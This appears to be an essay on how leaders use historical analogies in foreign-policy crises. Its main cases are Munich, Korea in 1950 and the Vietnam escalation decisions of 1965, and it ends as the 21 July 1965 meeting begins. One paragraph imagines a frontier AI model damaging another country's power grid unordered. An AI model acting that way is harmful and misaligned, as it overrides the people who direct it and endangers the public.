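# Historical Analogies as Decision Templates in Foreign-Policy Crises

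## Historical analogies and crisis decisions

A historical analogy is an inference that because two events separated in time are alike in one respect, they are also alike in another. Political leaders often draw such inferences, especially when faced with unexpected danger. In 1990 and 1991, for instance, officials in George H. W. Bush's administration constantly compared Iraq's seizure of Kuwait with Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the war they were contemplating with the one the United States had lost in Vietnam. People who accept such a comparison tend to accept other judgements along with it. If Kuwait is like Czechoslovakia, then the aggressor will want more and should be resisted now. A leader who takes from a past event a whole set of judgements about what is happening, what is at stake and what to do is using that event as a decision template.

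Much of the scholarship on policymakers' use of historical analogies goes back to three people. The historian Ernest May argued in *Lessons of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers usually use history badly. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986), on how officials could use it better. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong drew on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to argue that leaders use analogies to think, not only to justify themselves. The historians Brands and Suri note in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* that May's and Neustadt's books still dominated the discussion decades after they came out.

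### The form of the inference

Khong writes a historical analogy as AX:BX::AY:BY. The source case, a past event A, shares a characteristic X with the present case, B. A also had a characteristic Y, so someone using the analogy to judge B infers that B will have Y too.

Suppose a neighbouring state closes a border bridge without warning. An adviser recalls that the same state closed a different bridge eight years ago and reopened it within a week once the government sent a mediator. The old closure is AX, today's closure is BX, and the reopening after mediation is AY. The adviser infers BY, that mediation will reopen today's bridge, and recommends sending a mediator. But suppose also that the earlier quarrel was over unpaid tolls, and that the neighbour is now moving troops up behind the bridge. The two closures still match as well as they did before, but the inference has lost its support,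 because mediation worked eight years ago by settling a toll dispute that doesn't exist today.

Philosophers who study analogy draw a weaker conclusion from the same form of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), known similarities between two things can give some support to the claim that they share a further one, but cannot guarantee it. That support can be very weak, as in one of the entry's examples. The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that because other planets orbit the sun, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, it was not unreasonable to think that living creatures inhabited them too. The similarities were real but had little to do with what makes life possible, and adding more of the same kind would not have strengthened his argument.

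Some historians doubt that one historical event can support sound inferences about another. Michael Howard, whom Brands and Suri quote, stressed that the circumstances of a past experience could never be precisely replicated, and Brands and Suri themselves think the differences between two periods almost always matter more than the similarities. But the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) pointed out in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* that every situation is new if one counts all its properties, even a careful repeat of a simple experiment, and that nobody could get through a day without treating new situations as instances of familiar ones. Hermann seems right that uniqueness alone does not invalidate an analogy. In the bridge example, the two closures differed in countless ways, but only the differences that bore on why mediation had worked weakened the analogy.

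### Metaphor, precedent, theory and base rate

Several other kinds of reasoning look like historical analogy, and officials switch between them in the same conversation. They justify different conclusions.

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another without claiming that any particular past event will repeat itself. When President Eisenhower spoke in April 1954 of a row of falling dominoes in South-East Asia, he was describing how the loss of one country might lead to the loss of the next. The metaphor could suggest a hypothesis worth checking, but it was not evidence for that hypothesis, because the way dominoes fall does not show how Thailand would behave.

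Legal precedent looks like historical analogy but follows a different logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that in the common law of England and the United States, a court bound by an earlier decision must either follow it or point to a relevant difference in the facts. This holds even if the judges believe that the earlier court got the law wrong. A president who thinks of 1938 has no such obligation. He is using that year to make a forecast, and he is free to choose another. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* likewise argues that a person reasoning by analogy picks a source from several candidates to help make the best decision now, whereas precedent binds even a decision-maker who disagrees with it.

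General theory starts from many cases. In *Knowledge for Statecraft*, a lecture he gave on receiving a political science prize, Alexander George (1999) described thirty years of comparing cases of deterrence, crisis management and other recurring problems to find the conditions under which a given strategy is likely to succeed. Anyone using these findings must then check whether those conditions hold in the present case. George thought it dangerous to draw lessons from one case. He criticized Neustadt and May for emphatically warning officials against relying on a single analogy without telling them how to draw sound lessons from many cases.

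A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar cases, and it yields a probability. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gives an example in McKinsey Quarterly from one of his own writing projects. He asked a colleague, Seymour, how other teams with comparable projects had fared, and Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and that finishing took seven to ten years. The team could learn something about its prospects from those numbers before anyone looked at its particular strengths or its plan. Analysts could, in principle, calculate base rates for diplomacy too. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the world had seen forty-seven international political crises since 1961, and an analyst could ask how many of them ended in war. Munich is a single case, so it provides no base rate on its own.

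### What makes a situation a crisis

People use the word "crisis" for almost any urgent problem, which Hermann thought was one reason why so many studies of crises had produced so little. He defined a foreign-policy crisis more narrowly, as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before the situation changes and they face a different decision, and takes them by surprise. The definition depends on how decision-makers see the situation, since that is what they act on. The North Korean attack of 1950 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were crises for Washington in this sense. Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum on Berlin was important but did not meet the definition.

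Leaders can make crisis decisions within days. President Truman first met his advisers about Korea on the evening of Sunday 25 June 1950, and he committed American ground troops early on Friday 30 June. In 1962, President Kennedy proclaimed a blockade of Cuba a week after his first meeting on the Soviet missiles there.

Each of the three marks of a crisis removes something officials would otherwise rely on. Because the threat is grave, a handful of top officials make the decision, and they have the authority to skip the usual bureaucratic procedures and the checking those involve. Because time is short, they can collect little new intelligence. Because the event is a surprise, they have no plan for it. Hermann expected them to rely instead on what they already had in mind, including "incomplete analogies with previous situations" and their existing opinion of whoever had caused the trouble.

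A comparison with the Berlin blockade of 1948 clarifies the role of surprise. The threat was high and time was short, but the Soviet Union had been restricting traffic to the city since January, and by early April the American commander in Germany, General Lucius Clay, had sent Washington a proposal for an airlift. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for the airlift to start the next day. Because he had a plan, he had less need of a historical parallel. Where no plan exists, a well-known past event is an attractive substitute. It requires no staff work, everyone already knows the story, and it comes with a remedy, either the policy used in the source case or the one people later wished they had used. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* makes a similar point about "radical uncertainty and severe time pressures", and concludes that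 scholars who want officials to give up analogies altogether will be disappointed.

Later evidence covers Hermann's hypotheses only in part. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 81 crises that crossed national borders and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions and managed the crisis. This supports the general idea that urgency and surprise matter, but it does not show that they push leaders towards analogies in particular. Leaders can also rely on analogies without a crisis in the strict sense, as American officials did throughout their months of argument about Vietnam in 1965.

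### Munich, Korea and Dien Bien Phu

Three source cases recur in the literature, largely because Khong found them the most important in the Vietnam debates.

At a conference in Munich that ended in the early hours of 30 September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain and his French counterpart Édouard Daladier agreed with Hitler and Mussolini that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. The Czechoslovak government had no part in the negotiations. Chamberlain hoped the concession would satisfy Hitler, but German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. On 1 September Germany invaded Poland, which brought Britain and France into the war two days later. People usually take the lesson to be that concessions to an aggressor only lead to further demands, and they still apply it. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* describes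 critics who argued that if the Trump administration let Russia keep eastern Ukraine, Russian assurances of peace would be worth no more than Hitler's.

**Korea, 1950 to 1953.** North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 and came close to overrunning it. Forces under United Nations command, whose foreign troops were mostly American, broke the invasion in September. In October they crossed the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and advanced towards the Chinese border. China then entered the war, and by early January 1951 its troops and the North Koreans had retaken Seoul, the southern capital. The front later settled near where the war had begun, and an armistice on 27 July 1953 left the country divided. People can draw two quite different lessons from Korea, that the intervention preserved South Korea and that the march north brought on a war with China.

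**Dien Bien Phu, 1954.** France had been fighting the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, since 1946 to keep control of Vietnam. In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied Dien Bien Phu, a remote valley in the north-west, hoping to draw the enemy into a battle that French firepower would win. The Viet Minh hauled artillery into the surrounding hills, attacked on 13 March 1954 and captured the base on 7 May. Eisenhower had considered American air strikes to save the garrison but decided against them. In July a conference in Geneva ended the French war and divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel. The natural lesson for anyone who later used the case as an analogy was that a Western power could have better weapons and still lose in Vietnam.

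Policymakers can agree on a source case and still disagree about what follows from it (in Khong's notation, they agree on A and disagree about Y). In 2009, while the Obama administration was debating whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, both sides were reading about Vietnam. Brands and Suri report that White House sceptics favoured Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, on the folly of gradual escalation in the 1960s. The Pentagon preferred Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which argues that the army had learned to fight the insurgency and might have salvaged something if support at home had not collapsed.

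### A crisis without a close precedent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and processing power. An international emergency caused by frontier AI, such as a model damaging another country's power grid without anyone ordering it to, would have no close precedent in diplomatic history. Governments would have no base rate from similar emergencies and no theory tested on them.

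Leaders seem to draw on history even when a crisis looks unprecedented. The best evidence comes from Iran, where militants seized the American embassy in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. Houghton (1996), in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations*, studied how President Carter's administration handled the seizure. Many of those involved thought it unique, yet they used a wide range of historical analogies to make sense of events and propose solutions. This is only one case, and Carter had months where Truman had days. Still, it suggests that novelty does not stop people from drawing comparisons, though it may leave them with less to go on when they choose one.

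The choice of analogy could decide much of a government's response to an AI emergency. An adviser who thinks of nuclear weapons will look for treaties and inspectors, and may come to see compute as something to count and control, like uranium. One who thinks of a pandemic will want early warning and containment, and one who remembers an explosion at a chemical plant will want to shut the site and find out what the operator did wrong. Some of these measures take days and others take years of negotiation. With five days to decide, as Truman had in 1950, a government would probably act on whichever comparison first convinced its senior officials.

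## The six judgements an analogy supplies

A remembered event can settle much of a decision because it answers several questions at once. Khong identified six of them. The first three give a leader a picture of the problem and a first idea of what to do about it:

1. What kind of situation is this?
2. What is at stake?
3. What response does the comparison imply?

The other three are for judging options, including options that nobody got from the analogy:

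4. How likely is the option to succeed?
5. Is it morally right?
6. What dangers come with it?

These are the six diagnostic tasks, and many analogies help with only some of them. The adviser in the bridge example got a response and a forecast from an old quarrel over tolls, but he could not learn from it how much his country stood to lose this time. When a source case serves as a full decision template, it supplies all six judgements at once, and good evidence for one can make the others look better supported than they are.

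### Korea before the invasion

President Truman's decision to defend South Korea in June 1950 involved all six judgements. The analogy's effect is fairly easy to see because his administration had already carefully assessed Korea's importance.

In September 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the United States had "little strategic interest" in keeping its troops and bases in Korea. They said that the garrison of some 45,000 men would be a liability if war broke out in the Far East, and that an American offensive on the Asian mainland would probably bypass the peninsula. If an enemy built bases in Korea, bombing them would take fewer resources than a large ground campaign (Truman Library, 1952). Truman said in November 1952 that the National Security Council had relied on this advice in 1948 and again in 1949, when it confirmed the withdrawal of American troops (Truman Library, 1952).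 In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, publicly described a Pacific defence perimeter that excluded Korea. At the beginning of that June, the policy was still to avoid sending forces there, according to the encyclopedia article *The Munich Analogy* (American Foreign Relations).

By the end of the month Truman had committed the air force, the navy and the army. In *"Lessons" of the Past*, May subtitled his chapter on this reversal "History Overpowering Calculation". In his account, the parallel with the 1930s made the earlier estimate of Korea's military value seem irrelevant to officials, who did not revise it.

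This contrast is slightly overstated. The 1947 memorandum dealt with whether to keep a garrison in Korea and how much the peninsula would matter in a wider war, but not with what to do if North Korea attacked the South alone. The Chiefs had also warned that a hasty withdrawal amid disorder would lower American prestige and might lose the United States cooperation in more important places. Officials therefore already had an argument about Korea's effect on other countries, but it was only a reservation in 1947 and became the main reason to act in June 1950.

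### The 1930s in June 1950

Truman was at home in Missouri when the news came and flew back to Washington the next day. In his memoirs he recalled thinking of Japan's seizure of Manchuria from China in 1931, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935, and Hitler's early moves, such as the annexation of Austria in 1938. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had condemned Japan and imposed weak sanctions on Italy, but no outside power had used force to stop any of the three. Each time the democracies failed to act, Truman wrote, "it had encouraged the aggressors to keep going ahead".

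His definition of the situation followed directly. Communism, in his words, "was acting in Korea just as Hitler, Mussolini and the Japanese had acted". Someone using a different comparison might have seen a civil war, since two Korean governments each claimed the whole country. Truman saw an international movement making its first open conquest. He was partly right. Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that Stalin approved and equipped the invasion, though Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had pressed him for permission. Rushay (2009), an archivist at the Truman Library, writes in *Harry Truman's History Lessons* that Truman treated almost every post-war conflict as part of the rivalry with Moscow and so tended to overlook nationalism and anticolonialism, especially in South-East Asia and Palestine.

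Defining the attack on Korea as the first in a series of conquests raised the stakes. Korea had little value as a place to station troops, but Truman believed that letting the attack go unchallenged would mean a third world war. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People on the Situation in Korea* (1950), he said that what was at stake was "nothing less than our own national security and the peace of the world".

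The analogy implied that the United States should resist early. Truman met his advisers at Blair House on the evening of 25 June. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) for that meeting records that Thomas Finletter, the air force secretary, stressed the analogy with the years between the world wars. He favoured taking calculated risks in the hope that action would keep the peace. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the United States had to draw the line somewhere, and Truman agreed.

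Predicting success was harder, because nobody had tried early resistance in the 1930s cases Truman had in mind. His forecast rested on a guess about what would have happened, which he made explicit in a speech of April 1951, reprinted by the website Beers and Politics: if the free countries had acted together while the aggression was small, there would probably have been no Second World War. For an actual success, he had to turn to another source case, Greece, where American aid had helped the government defeat a communist insurgency between 1947 and 1949. "Korea is the Greece of the Far East," he told an aide, according to the New Statesman, adding that if the Americans were tough now, the other side would not take "any next steps". But the Americans had sent Greece money, weapons and advisers to fight guerrillas, so that case was weak evidence about what it would take to stop an army with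 tanks.

Intervention could also count as a success without victory in Korea. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) for the second Blair House meeting, on 26 June, records Acheson saying that it was important to do something even if the effort failed. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, thought the action would "save the situation" even if they lost Korea. These remarks make most sense if the main aim was to influence what Moscow tried next.

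The moral judgement drew on the League's record. Ethiopia, a member, had appealed to the League and received no useful help. Now South Korea was appealing to the United Nations, and Truman felt some responsibility for the organisation. It had been "our idea", he said, and "in this first big test we just couldn't let them down". On 26 June he told his advisers that they must do everything they could "for the United Nations". Bradley seems to have been less earnest. The previous evening he had proposed acting "under the guise of aid to the United Nations", which sounds more like a point about presentation.

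Truman used the 1930s to explain the danger of doing nothing. In a message to Congress on 19 July, he recalled how unopposed aggression "bred more aggression and eventually war" (Truman Library, 1950). The analogy offered much less on the dangers of fighting, so officials had to identify those in other ways. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, would not assume that the Soviet Union would stay out, and he noted that Soviet jets would operate from much closer bases. Truman ordered plans for destroying those bases. Neither set of minutes mentions the possibility that China would enter the war in Korea, as it did that autumn.

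### What the framework predicts

If a leader accepts an analogy, Khong's framework should let us predict which kinds of response he will favour and which he will reject, but not every detail of what he does.

Truman himself drew the main line between the options in a speech on 1 September 1950. He said that the free nations could have limited themselves to diplomatic protests, and that this "would have been the course of appeasement" (Truman Library, 1950). Protest alone failed all three tests for options because it had not moved Japan out of Manchuria, it would abandon the victim, and it would invite the next attack. Several more forceful options passed these tests, and the analogy did much less to help choose among them.

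| Option | Verdict from the 1930s | What Truman did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomatic protest alone | Ruled out as appeasement | Rejected it |
| Arms, air and naval support | Favoured | Ordered supplies on 25 June and full air and naval support on 26 June |
| Ground troops | Acceptable, but necessary only if lesser measures fail | Approved them on 30 June |
| Advance into North Korea | No clear answer | Said "not yet" on 26 June and approved it in September |

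The decision about ground troops best shows the limits of the analogy. On 25 June Bradley and Frank Pace, the army secretary, both had doubts about sending them. Johnson opposed it outright, although he had just agreed with Finletter, who had raised the 1930s. The next evening Truman said, "I don't want to go to war". He changed course after General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in the Far East, visited the front on 29 June and reported that the South Koreans could not hold without American soldiers. The analogy helps explain why Truman was unwilling to give up at that point, but the news from the battlefield explains why he sent troops on the 30th and not on the 25th.

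The analogy left the question of how far to advance into North Korea even more open. After China entered the war, Truman and MacArthur both appealed to Munich while disagreeing about how far to fight. In December 1950 Truman promised to take every honourable step to avoid a general war, but said he would not engage in appeasement. American Foreign Relations recounts that MacArthur called a British idea for a demilitarised zone south of the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border, appeasement too. Truman dismissed him the following April. Munich gave both men a reason not to yield to an aggressor, but it had little bearing on where to stop once the aggressor was in retreat.

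### Analogies and schemas

In psychology, a schema is an abstract rule or pattern generalised from experience, such as "aggressors grow when appeased". A historical analogy refers to a particular event, with its own actors and order of events. Truman used both: he recalled several cases, noticed that the same thing had happened "each time", and inferred a rule. In his address of 19 July, he stated the rule with almost no reference to those cases: "Appeasement leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war."

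Truman could have concluded from the rule alone that the United States should oppose North Korea, but not that the future of the United Nations depended on doing so. That second conclusion came from matching the United Nations with the League, which appears in the stories of Manchuria and Ethiopia but not in the rule.

Cases are also easier to check. A historian can investigate whether Mussolini would have backed down in 1935 if Britain had closed the Suez Canal to his troopships. A rule separated from its cases gives the historian much less to work with, and the person who holds it may no longer remember what it was based on. A rule drawn from three cases may also be no safer than an analogy with one. Truman's cases all led up to the same world war, and he left out disputes that concessions had settled, such as those in which Britain gave way to the United States around 1900.

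### Other ways of dividing the work

The political scientist Yaacov Vertzberger divides the uses of history differently, into four functions: defining the situation, marking out the roles of those involved, determining a strategy and justifying it to others. Khong's list has no separate place for roles, which is a gap in the Korean case. The United States had never joined the League, but in 1950 Truman saw the country as the leading member of the League's successor, the United Nations. That helps explain why he thought the response was America's job. Khong can fit this under stakes or morality, though a little awkwardly. He leaves out justification because his subject is how leaders decide.

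Mark Schlesinger and Richard Lau, who studied how people make sense of health policy by comparing it with familiar institutions, use only description, prediction and prescription. Their list is simpler because description covers both the situation and the stakes, and prediction covers both success and danger. But moral judgement then falls under prescription, where it is hard to tell "this will work" from "this is right".

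Dominic Tierney makes that distinction central. He separates strategic analogies, which leaders use to judge what will work, from moral analogies, which they use to judge what is right. His main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when some of President Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Their point was that the United States would be behaving as Japan had in 1941, which gave them no reason to expect the strike to fail. In Khong's terms, they were using the analogy mostly for the fifth task. Tierney's distinction probably applies better to uses of an analogy than to analogies themselves, since Truman used the 1930s to argue both that appeasement was wrong and that it did not work.

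### Overlap and hindsight

One objection to Khong's list is that the tasks overlap. Once Truman had defined the invasion of South Korea as aggression like that of the 1930s, the stakes and the response largely followed. Similarly, an option that is unlikely to succeed is usually dangerous too.

The reply is that people can agree on one judgement and still differ on another. Johnson accepted the case for taking risks but opposed ground troops. Acheson wanted to act even if the action failed, so his view of the stakes did not depend on the odds of success. The chance of success and the danger are also separate judgements. The advance into North Korea in October 1950 came close to its aim of destroying the northern regime, but it also brought China into the war. Still, the complaint has some force. If an official's definition of the situation already contains the response, as "an aggressor we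 must stop" does, a researcher should count it as one piece of evidence for the framework, not three.

The other worry is that a researcher with enough source cases to choose from can fit any decision to the framework afterwards. Suppose Truman had stayed out of Korea. A researcher could then have pointed to 1914, when a local quarrel drew in one great power after another, and argued that the memory of it defined the situation, raised the stakes and made intervention look dangerous.

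Khong's framework avoids this only if the researcher first identifies the analogy, using evidence from before the decision, and then asks which options it excludes. The framework can then be proved wrong, as it would have been if Truman had accepted the parallel with the 1930s but only protested at the United Nations.

Truman did not do that, so Korea counts in the framework's favour, but not by much. The minutes of the two Blair House meetings contain only one explicit reference to the 1930s, a sentence from Finletter. Truman's account of his thoughts on the plane comes from memoirs he published at least five years later. Some of those present also had reasons to act that had nothing to do with Hitler. Admiral Forrest Sherman, the chief of naval operations, told the first meeting that Korea was a strategic threat to Japan, a conclusion he had reached while planning attacks on Japan during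 the war. An official who thought only about Japan could have favoured much the same measures that week. A harder test would be a decision in which officials held rival analogies that pointed to different options, as they did over Vietnam in 1965.

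## Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in the Vietnam decisions of 1965

President Lyndon Johnson took the United States into the Vietnam War in two steps, approving sustained bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965 and committing ground troops on a large scale in July. Both times he could have done much less, and some of his advisers wanted him to do much more. Khong argues that analogies with Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu can account for these choices. Officials in Washington knew all three cases and drew conflicting conclusions from them, which makes 1965 a harder test of Khong's framework than Truman's decision in 1950.

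### The two decisions and their alternatives

By late 1964 South Vietnam was losing to the Viet Cong, as Americans called the communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam's government in Hanoi. South Vietnam's government had been unstable since generals overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963. The United States had some 23,000 advisers and support troops in the country but no ground combat units.

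On 5 October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent three senior colleagues a long memorandum that, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. Two weeks later William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, circulated five options of his own in a paper that he said contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of. One was to "wink at" negotiations among the Vietnamese themselves. Neither man listed a simple withdrawal. By the end of November a working group had narrowed the choice to carrying on as before, bombing hard and fast, or bombing gradually while offering to talk.

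In early February 1965 the Viet Cong attacked an American air base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. President Johnson ordered an air strike on the North in return. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, recommended going further in a memorandum of 7 February, which the historian KC Johnson reprints in *Vietnam & Cold War*. Bundy proposed "a policy of sustained reprisal", meaning air and naval action in response to the whole Viet Cong campaign rather than to single attacks. The bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, was under way by early March. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 5*, a chapter of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that two Marine battalions landed at Da Nang that month to defend an air base that supported the bombing. They were the first American ground combat forces on the Asian mainland since the Korean War.

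The bombing did not turn the war around. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recommended in July that Johnson raise the force to about 175,000 men and call up 235,000 reservists. Late that month Johnson put five options to his advisers, which he recalled in the memoir excerpted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*:

1. Bring the enemy "to his knees" with the long-range bombers of the Strategic Air Command.
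2. Pack up and go home.
3. Stay at the present strength, losing territory and taking casualties.
4. Ask Congress for great sums of money, call up the reserves, declare an emergency and go on a war footing.
5. Give the commanders the men and supplies they said they needed, without those emergency measures.

He chose the fifth. On 28 July he announced that American forces would rise from 75,000 to 125,000 men, with more to follow.

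### What each analogy implied

An official who saw South Vietnam as another South Korea had a reason to fight for it, but the memory of China's entry into the Korean War gave him a reason to be careful about attacking the North. Gradual bombing suited both concerns because the Americans could raise the pressure on Hanoi a little at a time and watch how Beijing reacted.

The fifth option in July had a similar attraction. Johnson wrote that if he mobilised the country, North Vietnam would ask China and the Soviet Union for help, and both would feel forced to give more. He did not want to make "threatening noises" by calling up large numbers of reserves. He does not mention Korea in that passage, so the connection with 1950 is an inference, though a natural one, since he was in the Senate when the Chinese crossed the Yalu.

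The Munich analogy made the stakes in Vietnam seem higher. While deliberating, Johnson wrote himself a note, quoted in *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021): "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich. Johnson's memoir suggests that he was not persuaded, since he wrote that he was convinced retreat "would open the path to World War III". The stakes also seemed high for other reasons. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, a 1964 policy paper, had already predicted that almost all of South-East Asia would probably fall under communist dominance or come to terms with it if South Vietnam were lost. Munich added the idea that a small concession now would cause a much larger war later.

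Officials who accepted the comparison with Dien Bien Phu expected the United States to fail. They reasoned that because the French had lost to much the same enemy on the same ground, sending more American troops would probably lead to a larger defeat. They could therefore support only options for getting out of Vietnam.

Applied to the five options of July, the three analogies give roughly these results:

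| Option | Korea | Munich | Dien Bien Phu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdraw | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Stay at the present strength | Reject, since the South would fall | Reject | Reject, since it only delays defeat |
| Send the troops requested | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Send them and mobilise | Doubtful, because of China | Accept | Reject |
| Strategic bombing | Reject, because of China | Accept | Little guidance |

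The Munich analogy rules out the two mildest options but cannot distinguish among the other three, just as it could not settle how far to advance in Korea. Only the Korean analogy singles out the option Johnson chose. Khong gives Korea the most weight of the three analogies mainly because it can explain both why the United States intervened and why it held back. *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) similarly argues that the Korean example helps explain both the intervention and the military options chosen for it. The article adds that by 1968 officials seemed to have forgotten why they had selected those options.

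Khong also counted how often officials compared Vietnam with other cases between 1950 and 1966, and tabulated the ten most frequent public and private analogies separately. The separation matters because a speechwriter will pick whatever comparison persuades voters, while a remark in a closed meeting is somewhat better evidence of what the speaker believed. Frequency is still a rough guide to influence, since an official might mention a case often because he found it convincing or because he had to keep arguing against it. The French war is an example of a case that officials had to argue against. The memorandum in which McGeorge Bundy set out to refute the comparison runs to nine pages, according to the Vietnam Center and Sam Johnson Vietnam Archive's record of the *Memorandum for the President* (1965).

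### Ball's case against the Korean parallel

Ball had doubted that Vietnam resembled Korea since at least November 1961, when two of President Kennedy's advisers proposed sending combat troops. He had often worked in Paris as a lawyer and knew the history of the French defeat well. White writes in *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* that Ball told McNamara the problem was "not one of repelling overt invasion" but of getting mixed up in a revolution with strong anti-colonial overtones. A few days later, Ball warned Kennedy that within five years there would be 300,000 American soldiers in the paddies and jungles. Kennedy replied that Ball was "crazier than Hell". American troop numbers in Vietnam passed 300,000 in the second half of 1966.

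In his memorandum of October 1964, Ball turned the point into a list of reasons why South Vietnam was not Korea:

- In Korea the United States had a clear mandate from the United Nations. In Vietnam it relied mainly on the request of the Saigon government.
- Many countries had sent troops to Korea, whereas the Americans were fighting in Vietnam with almost no outside help. TIME, in a comparison it published the following summer, put the other foreign contingents in Korea at 40,000 men from 15 nations.
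- South Korea's government in 1950 was stable and had broad support. Saigon's was in chaos.
- The South Koreans were newly independent and fresh for a fight. The Vietnamese had been at war for almost twenty years.
- The Korean War began when an army crossed a recognised border. In South Vietnam there was only slow infiltration, in support of an insurgency that many local people backed.

The last difference weakened the analogy most. The Americans had saved South Korea by stopping an army and then holding a line against it. In South Vietnam there was no line, and many of the enemy's recruits came from the population the Americans were supposed to be defending. Others had seen this before Ball. A 1954 document published by the Office of the Historian called the fighting in Vietnam a civil war, without aggression of the Korean kind. Jorden (1963), a State Department official, examined the evidence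 on infiltration and concluded privately that the South Vietnamese population was the primary source of Viet Cong manpower. Two years later he wrote the department's public statement of its position, "Aggression from the North", which denied that the war was a "spontaneous and local rebellion" and so fitted the Korean analogy much better than his earlier conclusion.

Ball's colleagues discussed his paper on 7 November and rejected it. Ball recalled that McNamara was "absolutely horrified" and regarded it as "next to treason". Ball had not sent Johnson a copy, because he did not want to distract him in the last weeks of an election campaign. White shows that it reached the president only on 24 February 1965, after he had decided to bomb. Ball did not object to the retaliatory strike or the longer campaign at the meetings of 6 and 8 February, though he sent Johnson a paper urging diplomacy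 on 13 February. Johnson therefore made the first decision without having seen the most detailed argument against the Korean parallel.

Unlike in the first decision, Johnson had Ball's arguments in front of him when he made the second. Ball opposed both more bombing and more troops in *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*, a late June paper that Teaching American History has republished. On 1 July he wrote directly to the president in *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam* (1965) that no one had shown that "a white ground force of whatever size" could win a guerrilla war in the jungle, among people who would not cooperate with it. He thought that once American casualties were heavy, the country could not stop short of complete victory without national humiliation, and he considered humiliation more likely than victory.

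Ball's papers varied in firmness. On 18 June he had told Johnson that he could accept a larger force for a trial period. In a 1971 oral history, *Interview II*, Ball described the whole series of memoranda as "a falling back" from his original, more categorical position.

### Bundy's answer on France

On 30 June, the day before Ball's paper on a compromise, McGeorge Bundy sent Johnson a memorandum on whether the French defeat was a useful analogy. The text, which is in Digital History's *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965), is an unusually explicit attempt by a senior official to test a historical comparison before a decision. Bundy went through the politics and the military position in Vietnam in each period, then opinion in France and in the United States. His figures for the two wars were these:

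| | French war, 1953–54 | American war, June 1965 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communist regulars | 125,000 | 64,600 |
| Other communist forces | 225,000 regional troops and part-time guerrillas | 110,000 to 130,000 irregulars and armed political staff |
| Communist total | 350,000 | Up to about 194,000 |
| Opposing total | 470,000, including 225,000 local troops | 320,000, including about 70,000 Americans |
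| Opposing troops per communist | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The ratios in the last row, calculated from his totals, slightly favour the Americans. But Bundy left North Vietnam's regular army, which he put at over 300,000 men, out of the 1965 total because it was "in the background". If Hanoi had sent a quarter of that army south, the ratio would have dropped to about 1.2, slightly worse than the French had. Another 100,000 Americans, the increase under discussion in July, would then only have restored the original ratio.

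Bundy put more weight on politics than on numbers. France was a colonial power trying to restore its rule, whereas the United States was helping at the request of successive Saigon governments. The French public had turned against the war, the National Assembly had refused to let conscripts serve in it, and governments in Paris kept changing. The United States was "politically strong and, in general, politically united". The French had been fighting for seven years, on a larger scale than the Americans had yet faced. Bundy concluded that the French and American situations were "not fundamentally analogous".

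Much of this was accurate. The Americans did not want a colony and were far richer and better armed than the French had been. But Bundy was comparing France at the end of its war with the United States near the beginning of its own. France was less tired and divided in 1946 than in 1954. The French precedent was useful mainly as a guide to what a long war might do to a country, so Bundy could not dismiss it on the grounds that the Americans had not fought one yet.

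Some of his own evidence also counted against his conclusion. He cited a Harris poll in which 62 percent approved of Johnson's handling of Vietnam, but in a Gallup poll he also cited, 26 percent wanted to stop military action, more than wanted either to continue the present course (20 percent) or to increase the effort (21 percent). He also described American support as the most significant source of stability in the South, without which the country "would quickly succumb". Vietnamese governments had depended on a foreign army in the French case too, an important similarity to which he gave no weight in his conclusion.

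### The meeting of 21 July

Johnson's advisers discussed McNamara's proposal at the White House on 21 July. Presidential aide Jack Valenti took handwritten notes. The transcript in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* is the fullest record of how the analogies came up.

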